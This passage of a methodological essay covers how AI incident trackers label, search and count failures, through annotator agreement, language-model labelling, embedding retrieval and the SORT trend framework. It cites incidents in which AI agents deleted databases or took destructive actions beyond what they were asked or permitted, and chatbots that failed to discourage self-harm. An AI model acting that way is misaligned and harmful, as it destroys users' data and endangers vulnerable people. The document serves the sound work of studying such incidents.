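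Hospital coding of the causes of injuries is about as consistent. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* reports an average kappa of 0.67, with a range of 0.48 to 0.93. Kappas from different taxonomies aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the number of categories and how common each one is. Still, Jiao and colleagues' results look ordinary next to those of older fields, which suggests that people who run AI trackers should expect disagreement to persist and plan for it. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators differ in culture and experience.

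An index can plan for disagreement by publishing each coder's labels. Two people independently classified every incident that CSET labelled, and the AI Incident Database has separate label sets for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. In the 100-incident example, a tester who wants high recall could retrieve the 40 incidents that at least one coder marked, while an analyst who wants high precision could use the 20 that both marked.

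### Labels from language models

Language models can fill most of the coverage gap. When a taxonomy changes, a curator can also use them to relabel every old record, which would take experts weeks. However, the models introduce a new source of error.

In April 2025, Mylius's spot-checks of the MIT tracker suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Each incident had ratings in ten harm categories, so the share of individual ratings that were off may have been lower. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. A one-point difference can put an incident below the threshold of a severity filter, which removes it from the search results.

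The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a more careful pilot in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then discussed and resolved their disagreements. The Initiative measured agreement on ordered scales, such as severity, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before the discussion, agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU AI Act risk levels.

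Eight language models then classified the same incidents, and the Initiative compared their answers with the reviewers' agreed labels. Several matched or beat the human baseline on severity, domain and cause. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the Initiative clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five taxonomies.

That baseline is easier to reach than it sounds, partly because the two reviewers often disagreed on severity. The human score also measures agreement between the reviewers, while each model's score measures its agreement with a consensus that both reviewers had shaped. With ten incidents, changing one label moves the agreement on domains by ten percentage points.

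The Initiative also improved its instructions by studying errors on the same ten incidents it used for scoring, and it plans to hold back a separate set for later checks. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its researchers had a model identify the work tasks involved in 100 incidents, then refined the prompt. Kappa between the model and the researchers rose from 0.76 to 0.97, but both figures come from the same 100 incidents, so agreement could easily be lower on new ones.

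A model can be consistent without being accurate. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a consistent model applies a category wrongly, it will misfile every similar case, and a whole type of failure may be missing from the heading where searchers expect it. Human coders' errors are more scattered, but a model's systematic error is easier to correct once somebody notices it.

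Checks on machine labels can also overlook missing labels. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a model labelled the AI harms in Reddit posts, and two researchers reviewed 129 of its labels on 60 posts. They judged 89 per cent correct, which is a measure of precision. Reviewers who look only at the labels a model has assigned cannot measure recall, because they don't check for harms the model failed to label.

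People leave out labels too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared people with language models on conversations that could belong to several categories at once. Some annotators labeled a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, although both could apply. Three language models that read the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three people were.

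### "Other", "unclear" and blank

Every fixed list of categories leaves some cases that fit only under a heading such as "other". Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star discuss these residual categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems, including the International Classification of Diseases. Records under "other" have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else, so the heading doesn't give a searcher a useful reference class.

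Several different situations can look alike in a database:

| Entry | What it should mean | What a searcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Other | the coder knows the answer, but no category fits | read these records for new kinds of failure |
| Unclear | the sources don't give the answer | look for later reports |
| Not applicable | the question doesn't suit the case, such as the technical fault behind a deepfake that worked as intended | leave the record out |
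| Blank | nobody has labelled the record | treat it as a possible match |

If a store merges these entries, an analyst cannot tell a new kind of failure from a record that nobody has read. Keeping them apart also shows how uncertain a figure is. Coders using an earlier CSET taxonomy rated the severity of 99 incidents, marking six as severe and 16 as unclear or unknown. The share of severe incidents could be from 6 per cent, if none of the 16 was severe, to 22 per cent, if all were.

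Jiao and colleagues could not assign a type of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents. They kept these in the counts of failure modes and left them out of the counts of individual harms. This uses as much of the data as possible, but the two sets of counts cover slightly different groups of incidents.

### What reporting forms ask for

Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the basic fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. Only AIAAIC had fields for sector, technology and purpose, and only the AI Incident Database had one for the harmed parties. Neither had a basic field for severity, cause or the version of the application. The hosted taxonomies supply some of what the AI Incident Database lacks, but coders can only label what a record or its sources contain, so a version number that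 no source mentions stays missing.

Official reporting forms could collect such details directly from companies. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents with the OECD's 29 criteria and a proposal from CSET:

| Form | The AI system | The cause | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | open questions at first, with the root cause left to a final report | focuses on affected users |
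| OECD | context of use, autonomy, other systems involved | set categories, such as over-reliance, misuse and human error, with room for detail | covers many groups, such as children and businesses |
| CSET | technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets | detailed categories from the start | also covers frequency and whether the harm can be remedied |

An analyst could use the Commission's version numbers to check whether a failure stopped after an update. The OECD's form has a category for over-reliance, so it is better for finding those cases across many products. To learn whether an update had reduced over-reliance, the analyst would need both the version number and the category on the same record.

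The forms also differ in when a reporter has to name a cause. Set categories make a report searchable immediately, but the reporter may have to guess. The Commission's open questions avoid an early guess and let coders sort the answers later, under categories that nobody had thought of when the report came in. However, Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers.

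The Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't formally define it, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. An analyst who used the field to compare how long incidents lasted would be mixing two measurements. Sidhu and colleagues mention, as one remedy, having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, but the form would also need to state which event the end date refers to.

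## Searching the text instead of the labels

Most incident records include the text of the original reports, which a tester can search directly when the labels are missing or doubtful. Software has become very good at recognising when two descriptions refer to the same event. It is much less reliable at connecting different events with the same cause, which are usually the ones a tester or forecaster needs.

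### From matching words to matching meanings

The simplest text search looks for the searcher's own words, but people choose very different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20 per cent. They calculated that if a system accepts only its designer's favourite word, users will fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations. Accepting unlimited synonyms improved the results several-fold. AI trackers have the same problem, since one journalist may write that an agent "wiped" a database and another that it "destroyed production data".

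Embedding search largely removes the need to list synonyms by hand. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software first computes and stores a vector for every record. When somebody enters a query, the same model turns it into a vector $q$. The software then compares $q$ with each record's vector $r$ and ranks the records by cosine similarity:

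$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

Allmendinger and colleagues applied this measure to word counts when they pooled three trackers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the query is (4, 3), a record at (8, 6) scores 1 because it points in the same direction. A record at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (−3, 4) scores 0.

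### Two reports of one event

The best results for AI incidents come from *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, which tested whether software could match a new report to the right incident in the AI Incident Database. The researchers took 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the database, trained their models on 75 per cent of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The software ranked the incidents by their similarity to each test report.

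| Method | Right incident in top three | Right incident in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with extra machine-written queries | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Best model that reads the report and incident together | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Best embedding model | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| The same embedding model, using titles alone | 77.2% | 85.5% |

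The comparison is somewhat unfair to BM25 because the embedding model had been trained on this database and BM25 had not. But the model didn't need much training. In a separate test, the researchers trained it on the reports in the order they had appeared. It put the right incident in the top three 92.1 per cent of the time when trained on only the earliest 571 reports, and 95.3 per cent of the time when trained on all 2,855. The length of a report's description also made little difference.

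An editor could already use such a tool, but in this test the right answer was always another report of the same event, and such reports share many incidental details. In the paper's example, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and both reports mention Amazon, New Jersey, the repellent and the 54 workers who needed treatment. An engineer looking for other robots that had damaged something dangerous would want cases with a different company, place and substance, and the 98.2 per cent doesn't measure how well the model would find those. The paper acknowledges that its method may miss causal mechanisms that the reports don't spell out.

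In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) included causes in the search, though again to find reports of the same event. From each of 264,776 news reports, they had a language model extract the people and organisations involved, the AI system, the cause, the course of events and the result. For every report they ran two embedding searches, one on the full article and one on the extracted details, and kept the 150 closest matches from each. A second model then decided which pairs described the same incident, which produced 54,386 incidents.

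Zhang and colleagues don't give separate results for the two searches, so it is unclear how much the extracted details helped. Searching on those details would still favour reports of the same event, because the text included names and systems as well as the cause. But their second model compares the causes of two reports separately, as one clue among many. Someone could reuse that comparison to search by cause alone, though nobody yet knows how well that would work.

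### Remembering by surface, judging by structure

Computer scientists met this difficulty decades ago in case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by recalling an old one and adapting its solution. Roger Schank and Janet Kolodner were among the field's pioneers. Its researchers called finding the right old case the indexing problem. They had to label each stored case with the situations in which it would be useful later, and describe each new problem in enough detail to match those labels. For the Replit deletion, a useful label might be "agent can change data that nobody can restore", which applies to many products other than coding platforms.

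Psychology experiments suggest that people facing a new failure usually don't readily think of an old one with the same cause if it happened in a very different setting. This counts against Schank's view that memories are indexed by abstract features such as goals and causes.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students memorise three stories and then asked them how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour. Any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, so the answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one of the stories, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined against large forces. He captures it by splitting his army into small groups that converge along different roads.

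When the researchers mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the solution, compared with 3 of 15 without the hint. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without the hint had the right precedent in memory but didn't think to use it. In another experiment, with no other stories to distract them, 43 per cent of students found the solution before the hint and 76 per cent had found it by the end. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

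In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested which similarities bring a story to mind. They had 36 students read 32 stories. A week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. In one of the old stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. Some new stories kept the causes but changed the characters. In one, a country sells computers to a neighbour after the neighbour's badly aimed missiles miss it. Other new stories kept similar characters but changed the causes. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers so that he will promise not to attack eagles, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries them.

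Other students rated each pair from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well one could predict the second story from the first. All the pairs shared some individual events, such as an attack.

| What else the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and the same causal structure | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| The same causal structure only | 12% | 4.16 |
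| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points but had almost no effect on soundness. Similar causal structure raised soundness but had little effect on recall. The students could recognise a good precedent when they saw one, but they mostly recalled stories with similar characters. In a further experiment, stories that shared only the characters reminded students of the old story more often (17 per cent) than stories with the same events and causes (7 per cent).

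Structure sometimes matters more than these figures suggest. In the first experiment in the series, shared causes raised recall from 25 to 44 per cent, though similar characters raised it to 78. Gentner and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Holyoak and Koh in which surface and structure had about equal influence. Safety engineers might also do better than students reading fables, but expertise may help more with judging cases than with remembering them. The paper describes research by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often began with a superficially similar problem but were quicker to reject it.

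This suggests that testers who rely on memory to find similar AI failures will tend to think of cases with the same product or setting, and would do better to judge a list of candidates from another source. Stating the principle first may also help. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people who had worked out what two cases had in common became better at recalling past events with the same structure.

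### Embeddings and different events

Embedding search does worse when it has to find different events of the same kind. *AISA* (2026) tested it on 965 accident reports from highway construction and similar work, which researchers had sorted into 46 activities. For each activity, the models had to find the accidents that happened during it. The best of the five models returned 23 per cent of them in its first ten results and 62 per cent in its first hundred.

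The first figure looks worse than it is because there were about 21 accidents per activity on average, so even a perfect list of ten would often include only half of them. The second figure is stronger evidence of poor search results, since the first hundred results made up over a tenth of the collection and still lacked 38 per cent of the relevant accidents. An activity is also easier to spot than a cause, because an accident report usually mentions what the worker was doing.

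Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, separated wording from structure more deliberately. For each of 500 mathematics problems, two embedding models searched a collection of 117,088 for an equivalent problem in different words. The collection also contained decoys with similar wording but different mathematics. When the equivalent was heavily reworded, neither model ranked it first for any of the 500 problems. One model put it in the top ten 55 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. In one case, a problem that differed from the original only by a reversed inequality sign scored 0.860, while the true equivalent scored 0.821.

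That test was designed to fool the software, and few incident reports contain deliberate decoys. Rashid and Kellis's other test was more natural and closer to AI failures. It used 336 records of an agent doing simulated household tasks of six types, such as heating something and putting it away. When given a new instruction, the best model returned a record of the right type as its first result 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random choice. But when the record also had to involve a different object and a different container, the best model succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a random choice. The drop from 75 per cent is too large to be luck, but the shortfall against a random choice could be luck, since with 118 queries it is the difference between 13 successes and about 17.

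The models had mostly matched texts about the same objects, such as mugs with mugs. Similarly, a tester who describes an agent that deleted a database without approval might find records of other deleted databases, including ones deleted by an attacker or an engineer, but miss a record of an agent that made unapproved payments. In this respect, embedding search groups records much as an index by product or harm would, although nobody chose those headings.

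None of these studies indexed one set of failure records by model, by harm and by mechanism, then ran the same queries on each index. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* came closest. It compared titles with full text, and word matching with embeddings, on the same records, but only for finding the same event. A direct experiment would need experts to mark the comparable cases for each query without seeing any index, so that their choices did not favour a particular index. Until someone does this, the claim that one index finds better precedents than another rests on examples, arguments and evidence from other fields.

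### A category written at search time

A searcher can also write a question and have a language model answer it for every record, rather than ranking records by similarity. For the Replit case, the question might be "Did an AI agent take a destructive action that nobody had asked for, with no attacker involved?" The records that get a yes form a new category, defined by the question. This category needs no taxonomy and covers old records as well as new ones. Mengesha and colleagues' method of sorting incidents into full and partial matches is similar.

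Rashid and Kellis tested a cheaper version. They gave a language model the first ten results of each embedding search and asked which one used the same technique or procedure, with instructions to ignore shared names and wording. They measured how much of the available improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{first-place rate after} - \text{first-place rate before}}{\text{top-ten rate} - \text{first-place rate before}}$$

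Three language models closed between 43 and 76 per cent of the gap on the household tasks and between 5 and 63 per cent on the mathematics problems, where the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 58 to 63 per cent on lightly disguised problems, far more than the other two, but only 5 to 7 per cent on heavily disguised ones, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 41 to 44 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from models having memorized famous competition problems.

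Even the best of these searches missed many matches. On the heavily disguised problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the better embedding model's first-place rate from zero to about 25 per cent. In 45 per cent of cases the right problem was not among the ten candidates, so Gemini could not have found it. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) had proposed a similar two-stage process as a model of human memory, in which a quick search for surface similarity precedes a careful comparison of structure. Their model has the same weakness, because the first stage discards distant precedents before the second can examine them.

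Reading every record avoids this, and AI trackers are small enough to allow it. Rashid and Kellis made 4,338 calls to AI models for $17.24. At that average price, asking one question about each of the 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker would cost about $6, though long records would cost more. An expert would need at least a working week to check about 800 incidents against one new label.

A language model's accuracy in classifying articles depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues checked their model on 2,000 articles about AI. It identified articles describing an AI risk with 96 per cent precision and 97 per cent recall. For articles reporting a specific incident, with an identifiable actor, system and time or place, precision was 90 per cent but recall was only 76 per cent, because the model missed 46 of 193 reports. Questions about causes may well be harder than either, since they require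 inferring why something happened. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) notes that language models had matched people at recognising analogies between similar stories, but often did worse than guessing when the stories came from distant domains. The strongest current models may do better than those tested here.

Searches for rare categories also return many false matches. Suppose that 40 of 1,600 incidents are relevant, and that a model accepts 95 per cent of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts 3 per cent of the rest. It returns 38 relevant incidents and about 47 irrelevant ones, so precision is only 45 per cent. A tester can read all 85 records and discard the irrelevant ones, but an analyst who used the raw count would report more than twice the true number of relevant incidents.

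The wording of the question given to a language model matters as much as the definitions in a taxonomy. A model asked whether the agent did something "nobody had asked for" might exclude the GPT-5.6 deletions, because the users had asked for something. It would probably include them if asked whether the agent "exceeded its permissions". Two analysts with the same purpose can therefore end up with different reference classes, and neither may notice. Running several wordings and reading the cases where they give different results would at least show how much the reference class depends on the wording.

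Searches can also be hard to repeat. Rashid and Kellis ran nominally the same embedding model on two servers, and for 18 of the 500 hardest queries, the right answer was in the top ten on only one of them. Anyone who bases an estimate on a search should save the question, the exact model and the list of records it returned. If other people reuse that list, it becomes another set of stored labels, which has the errors of machine labels and is only as current as its last update.

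Searchers still have to think of what to look for. A tester who has never considered that an agent might act destructively without an attacker will not search for such cases, but might come across the heading by accident while browsing a list of mechanisms. A fixed taxonomy is therefore useful even if most of its labels are blank.

### Facts the records never held

Searching the text can only find facts that someone wrote down. A language model could read the whole Agent Incident Registry in a few minutes, but it couldn't identify which safeguards work, because most of the sources don't include that information. Similarly, no search could distinguish EchoLeak from attacks that relied on a different error by the agent, because the public accounts don't specify which error Copilot made.

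Even a detailed account may contain only an opinion about the cause. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports since 1976, each with some fixed fields and a free-text narrative. *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014) describes software that read the narratives and assigned up to 14 contributing factors. It had to use the narratives because that is where the people filing reports discuss what they think caused the incident. A search for a cause therefore finds the incidents that those people blamed on it. Pilots and mechanics at least witnessed the events they report, whereas most reports in AI trackers come from journalists who did not.

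The order of events also matters. A search for fatigue and a missed alarm will find a pilot's report that mentions both, whether fatigue caused the pilot to miss the alarm or a night of alarms caused the fatigue. A language model can tell which happened only if the narrative includes that information.

Negative facts are especially hard to find in the text because journalists usually mention an attacker if they know of one, but seldom write that there was none. A model that answers "no attacker" for every article that doesn't mention one will mix true accidents with attacks that nobody had discovered when the article appeared. The searcher can reduce this problem by allowing "not stated" as an answer and requiring a quotation from the article for every yes or no.

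A quotation only shows that the record contains the claim, though. A model that read only the OECD's mistaken summary of the 2026 security tests could quote it accurately and still file OpenAI's case under the wrong cause. Someone would have to compare the summary with the other reports or the developer's logs to find the mistake.

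## From retrieved cases to a forecast

Suppose a search returns ten cases in which an agent destroyed data without being asked. To convert this count into the rate that a forecast needs, an analyst has to know how many times agents could have done this and how many such incidents are missing from the store.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of cases in a store is the product of three quantities:

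$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failures per exposure} \times \text{chance of being recorded}$$

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, such as agent runs, miles driven or conversations. An invented example shows how the three can move in different directions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
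| Failures per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of being recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 10 | 30 |

Recorded cases triple from 10 to 30 even though each run is half as likely to fail. An analyst who sees only those two counts cannot rule out that usage stayed the same and each run became three times as likely to fail.

The chance that a case is recorded is the hardest of the three to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and pass it on to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If seven in ten cases made it through each step, only about 12 per cent would reach the database.

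Cases drop out even at the first step, inside companies with full access to their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Fraud cases drop out later, when victims don't report them. Mengesha and colleagues quote research based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, suggesting that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that still holds, the number of victims is about 20 times the number who complain.

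Some kinds of failure are more likely to be recorded than others, as the Agent Incident Registry's figures on disclosure routes showed. This skews comparisons between them, whereas a low but equal chance of recording would do little damage. For example, a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may run for years and be replaced without anyone noticing the pattern.

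### What aviation reports can measure

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has far more records than any AI tracker, yet NASA, which runs it, refuses to calculate frequencies from them. NASA includes a warning with every set of reports it sends out. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set about drones, it states that reports are voluntary and so cannot be used "to infer the prevalence" of a problem. The system receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which might be more than half of all such deviations or a small fraction. Near-collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know the reporting system better.

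Incentives also affect what people report. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report an incident within ten days, and it acknowledges that some may report to reduce their own culpability. In about a third of the 50 records in the drone set, a drone pilot admits to flying somewhere without permission. That share is a poor guide to how often drone pilots do so, because those who broke a rule have an extra reason to report. The size of the set doesn't show frequency either, because every ready-made set contains 50 records, whatever the topic, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

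The same briefing contains a trend that is easy to misread. The system received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 (a fall of 39 per cent) and 106,087 in 2023. The briefing gives no reason for the fall, but the obvious explanation is a drop in exposure, since the pandemic grounded a large share of the world's aircraft in 2020. Someone with only the counts might have concluded that flying became much safer that year and then more dangerous again.

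NASA treats the counts only as a lower bound on the number of events that occurred. It considers the narratives more valuable because they explain what happened and why.

One way around the problem is to survey a sample of pilots instead of waiting for them to submit reports. NASA tried this between 2001 and 2004, but a National Research Council committee reviewed the results and advised against using them to estimate rates or trends. A better way of collecting reports therefore does not guarantee a usable rate.

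### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate trends in AI harm despite these difficulties. Their four-part question, which they call SORT, is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the Subject at risk, the Opportunity for harm, the Risk event to count and the Timeframe. The first two parts define the exposure and the third defines the harm, so the analyst has to choose a denominator along with the numerator.

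The full matches, which fit every part of the question, give a lower bound on the harm. To estimate the total, the analyst looks for an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If there is none, the analyst combines indirect measures. If that isn't possible either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. When the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

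The analyst then compares two periods. This is less ambitious than estimating a rate for either one, and it has the advantage that a stable bias cancels out. If a database catches 5 per cent of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still right. The result is one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising | urgent attention |
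| Mitigating | rising | falling | close monitoring |
| Concentrating | falling | rising | measures for the people still exposed |
| Receding | falling | falling | continue as before |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence doesn't establish either direction. The labels don't describe the amount of harm, so a "mitigating" harm can be large and growing, as long as exposure grows faster.

### Chatbots and self-harm

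The main case study concerns conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count from those matches | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
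| Full matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |

Depending on the row, the harm grew by two-thirds, threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or several thousandfold.

The jump in the harm count comes from how the AI Incident Database divides events into records. Of the 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite entries, which describe a general pattern. One composite entry covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another covered chatbot characters that researchers judged to be designed to promote harm. These two entries account for almost the whole increase. The matching program's rules also bar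 inferring a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only two.

Most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches were composite stories or repeated coverage of the same cases and the lawsuits that followed. A lawsuit can keep a case in the news for years after the monitor's four-day window has closed. After removing the composites and duplicates, the researchers had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

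The researchers therefore built their estimates from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated that chatbots together had about 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. At 34 million users, 0.15 per cent is about 51,000 conversations a week. Adding up the weeks gives roughly 4 million such conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

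For the share of harmful responses, they used OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations about self-harm. They read these as showing undesired responses in about 60 per cent of conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per exposure fell from 60 to 33 per cent, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this quotient upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

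The fall depends almost entirely on one company's test results. The number of users affects both harm and exposure, so it mostly cancels out, leaving the assumed drop in the share of undesired responses. The researchers applied that drop to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking from around 80 to around 60 per cent. They point out that most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, and that teenagers favour character-based chatbots, which are designed to agree with them. A question restricted to those products might have a different answer. The incident records helped the researchers understand the harm, but 12 matches barely constrain an estimate of 4 million.

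To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a factor. A factor of two means a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A program draws values for harm ($H$) and exposure ($E$) in both years from log-normal distributions, which are symmetrical on a scale of ratios, and calculates the change in harm per exposure:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{H_2}{H_1} - \ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}$$

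The central estimates give $\Delta$ = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, and a negative value means that each conversation has become safer. With factors of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, about 82 per cent of draws show a clear fall and about 14 per cent a clear rise. To account for doubt about the direction, the program gives the four trajectories a total weight equal to the difference between these two percentages, about 68 per cent, and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6 per cent Mitigating, 31.6 per cent Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent Escalating.

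The decimal places suggest more precision than the method has, because the researchers estimated the factors only roughly. If they had chosen 1.5 for harm as well, the same formulas would have put Mitigating at about 79 per cent.

### Where the data are better, and where they run out

Driverless cars are an easier case because US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. It recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The program gave Mitigating a probability of 91 per cent.

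The mileage for 2025 is the weakest part of this estimate. The researchers derived it from Waymo's own total and the average of two figures for Waymo's share of driverless miles, 49 and 68 per cent. Using 68 per cent alone would lower the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raise the rate to about 7.5. The rate would still be below 9.4, so the conclusion would not change.

A forecaster can use a rate to estimate future crashes. If the cars drove 300 million miles in the next year at 5.4 crashes per million, they would have about 1,620 crashes. If the rate fell again by the same proportion, they would have about 940. The forecaster still has to decide which is more likely, but others can separately check the stated assumptions about exposure and risk behind both figures.

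The researchers classified neither the harm nor the trajectory of wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition matches, because the data were too thin and nobody publishes how many searches state and local police make. The AI Incident Database returned six incidents that fully matched in each of 2022 and 2024, but the estimated number of people harmed rose from six to between 15 and 71. A list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union had two cases in each year.

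Deliberate harms are harder still, because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failed ones go unreported. The researchers found complaint figures for investment fraud, but no data on how many people had received a deepfake pitch and ignored it. They thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, but declined to classify the trend.

### Narrow classes and broad ones

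Even with a good denominator, an analyst faces Venn's choice between a narrow class with a few close matches and a broad class with many looser ones.

The twelve invented records gave recurrence rates of 1/4, 2/5 and 3/4, depending on the index. A confidence interval shows how little such small classes establish. The Wilson interval is a version that works tolerably well for small samples. For a share $p$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

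$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit for 3/4 at 117 per cent, which is impossible. The Wilson intervals stay within range, but they are very wide:

| Class | Recurred | 95% interval | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/4 (25%) | 5–70% | 29% |
| Data loss | 2/5 (40%) | 12–77% | 37% |
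| Unprompted destructive action | 3/4 (75%) | 30–95% | 54% |

All three intervals include everything from 30 to 70 per cent, so the records don't show that the classes differ. With a hundred times as many records and the same shares, the intervals would be about 21–29, 36–44 and 71–79 per cent. The analyst would then know that the three classes have different rates, but would still have to decide which class the new case belongs in. The calculation also treats the records as a random sample of their class, so the intervals don't account for cases that journalists ignored or coders mislabelled.

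The last column of the table shows partial pooling, which combines a narrow class with a broad one. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ cases in the narrow class recurred, and the rate in the broad class is $p_0$. The pooled estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

Here $m$ is the weight the analyst gives the broad class, measured in narrow cases. The broad class is all twelve records, of which four recurred, so $p_0$ is 1/3. With $m = 4$, the estimate for unprompted destructive action is (3 + 4/3)/(4 + 4), or 54 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. If the analyst uses all three labels at once, only one record remains, and its raw recurrence rate is 100 per cent. The pooled estimate is a more sensible 47 per cent. As a narrow class grows, the broad class has less effect on the estimate.

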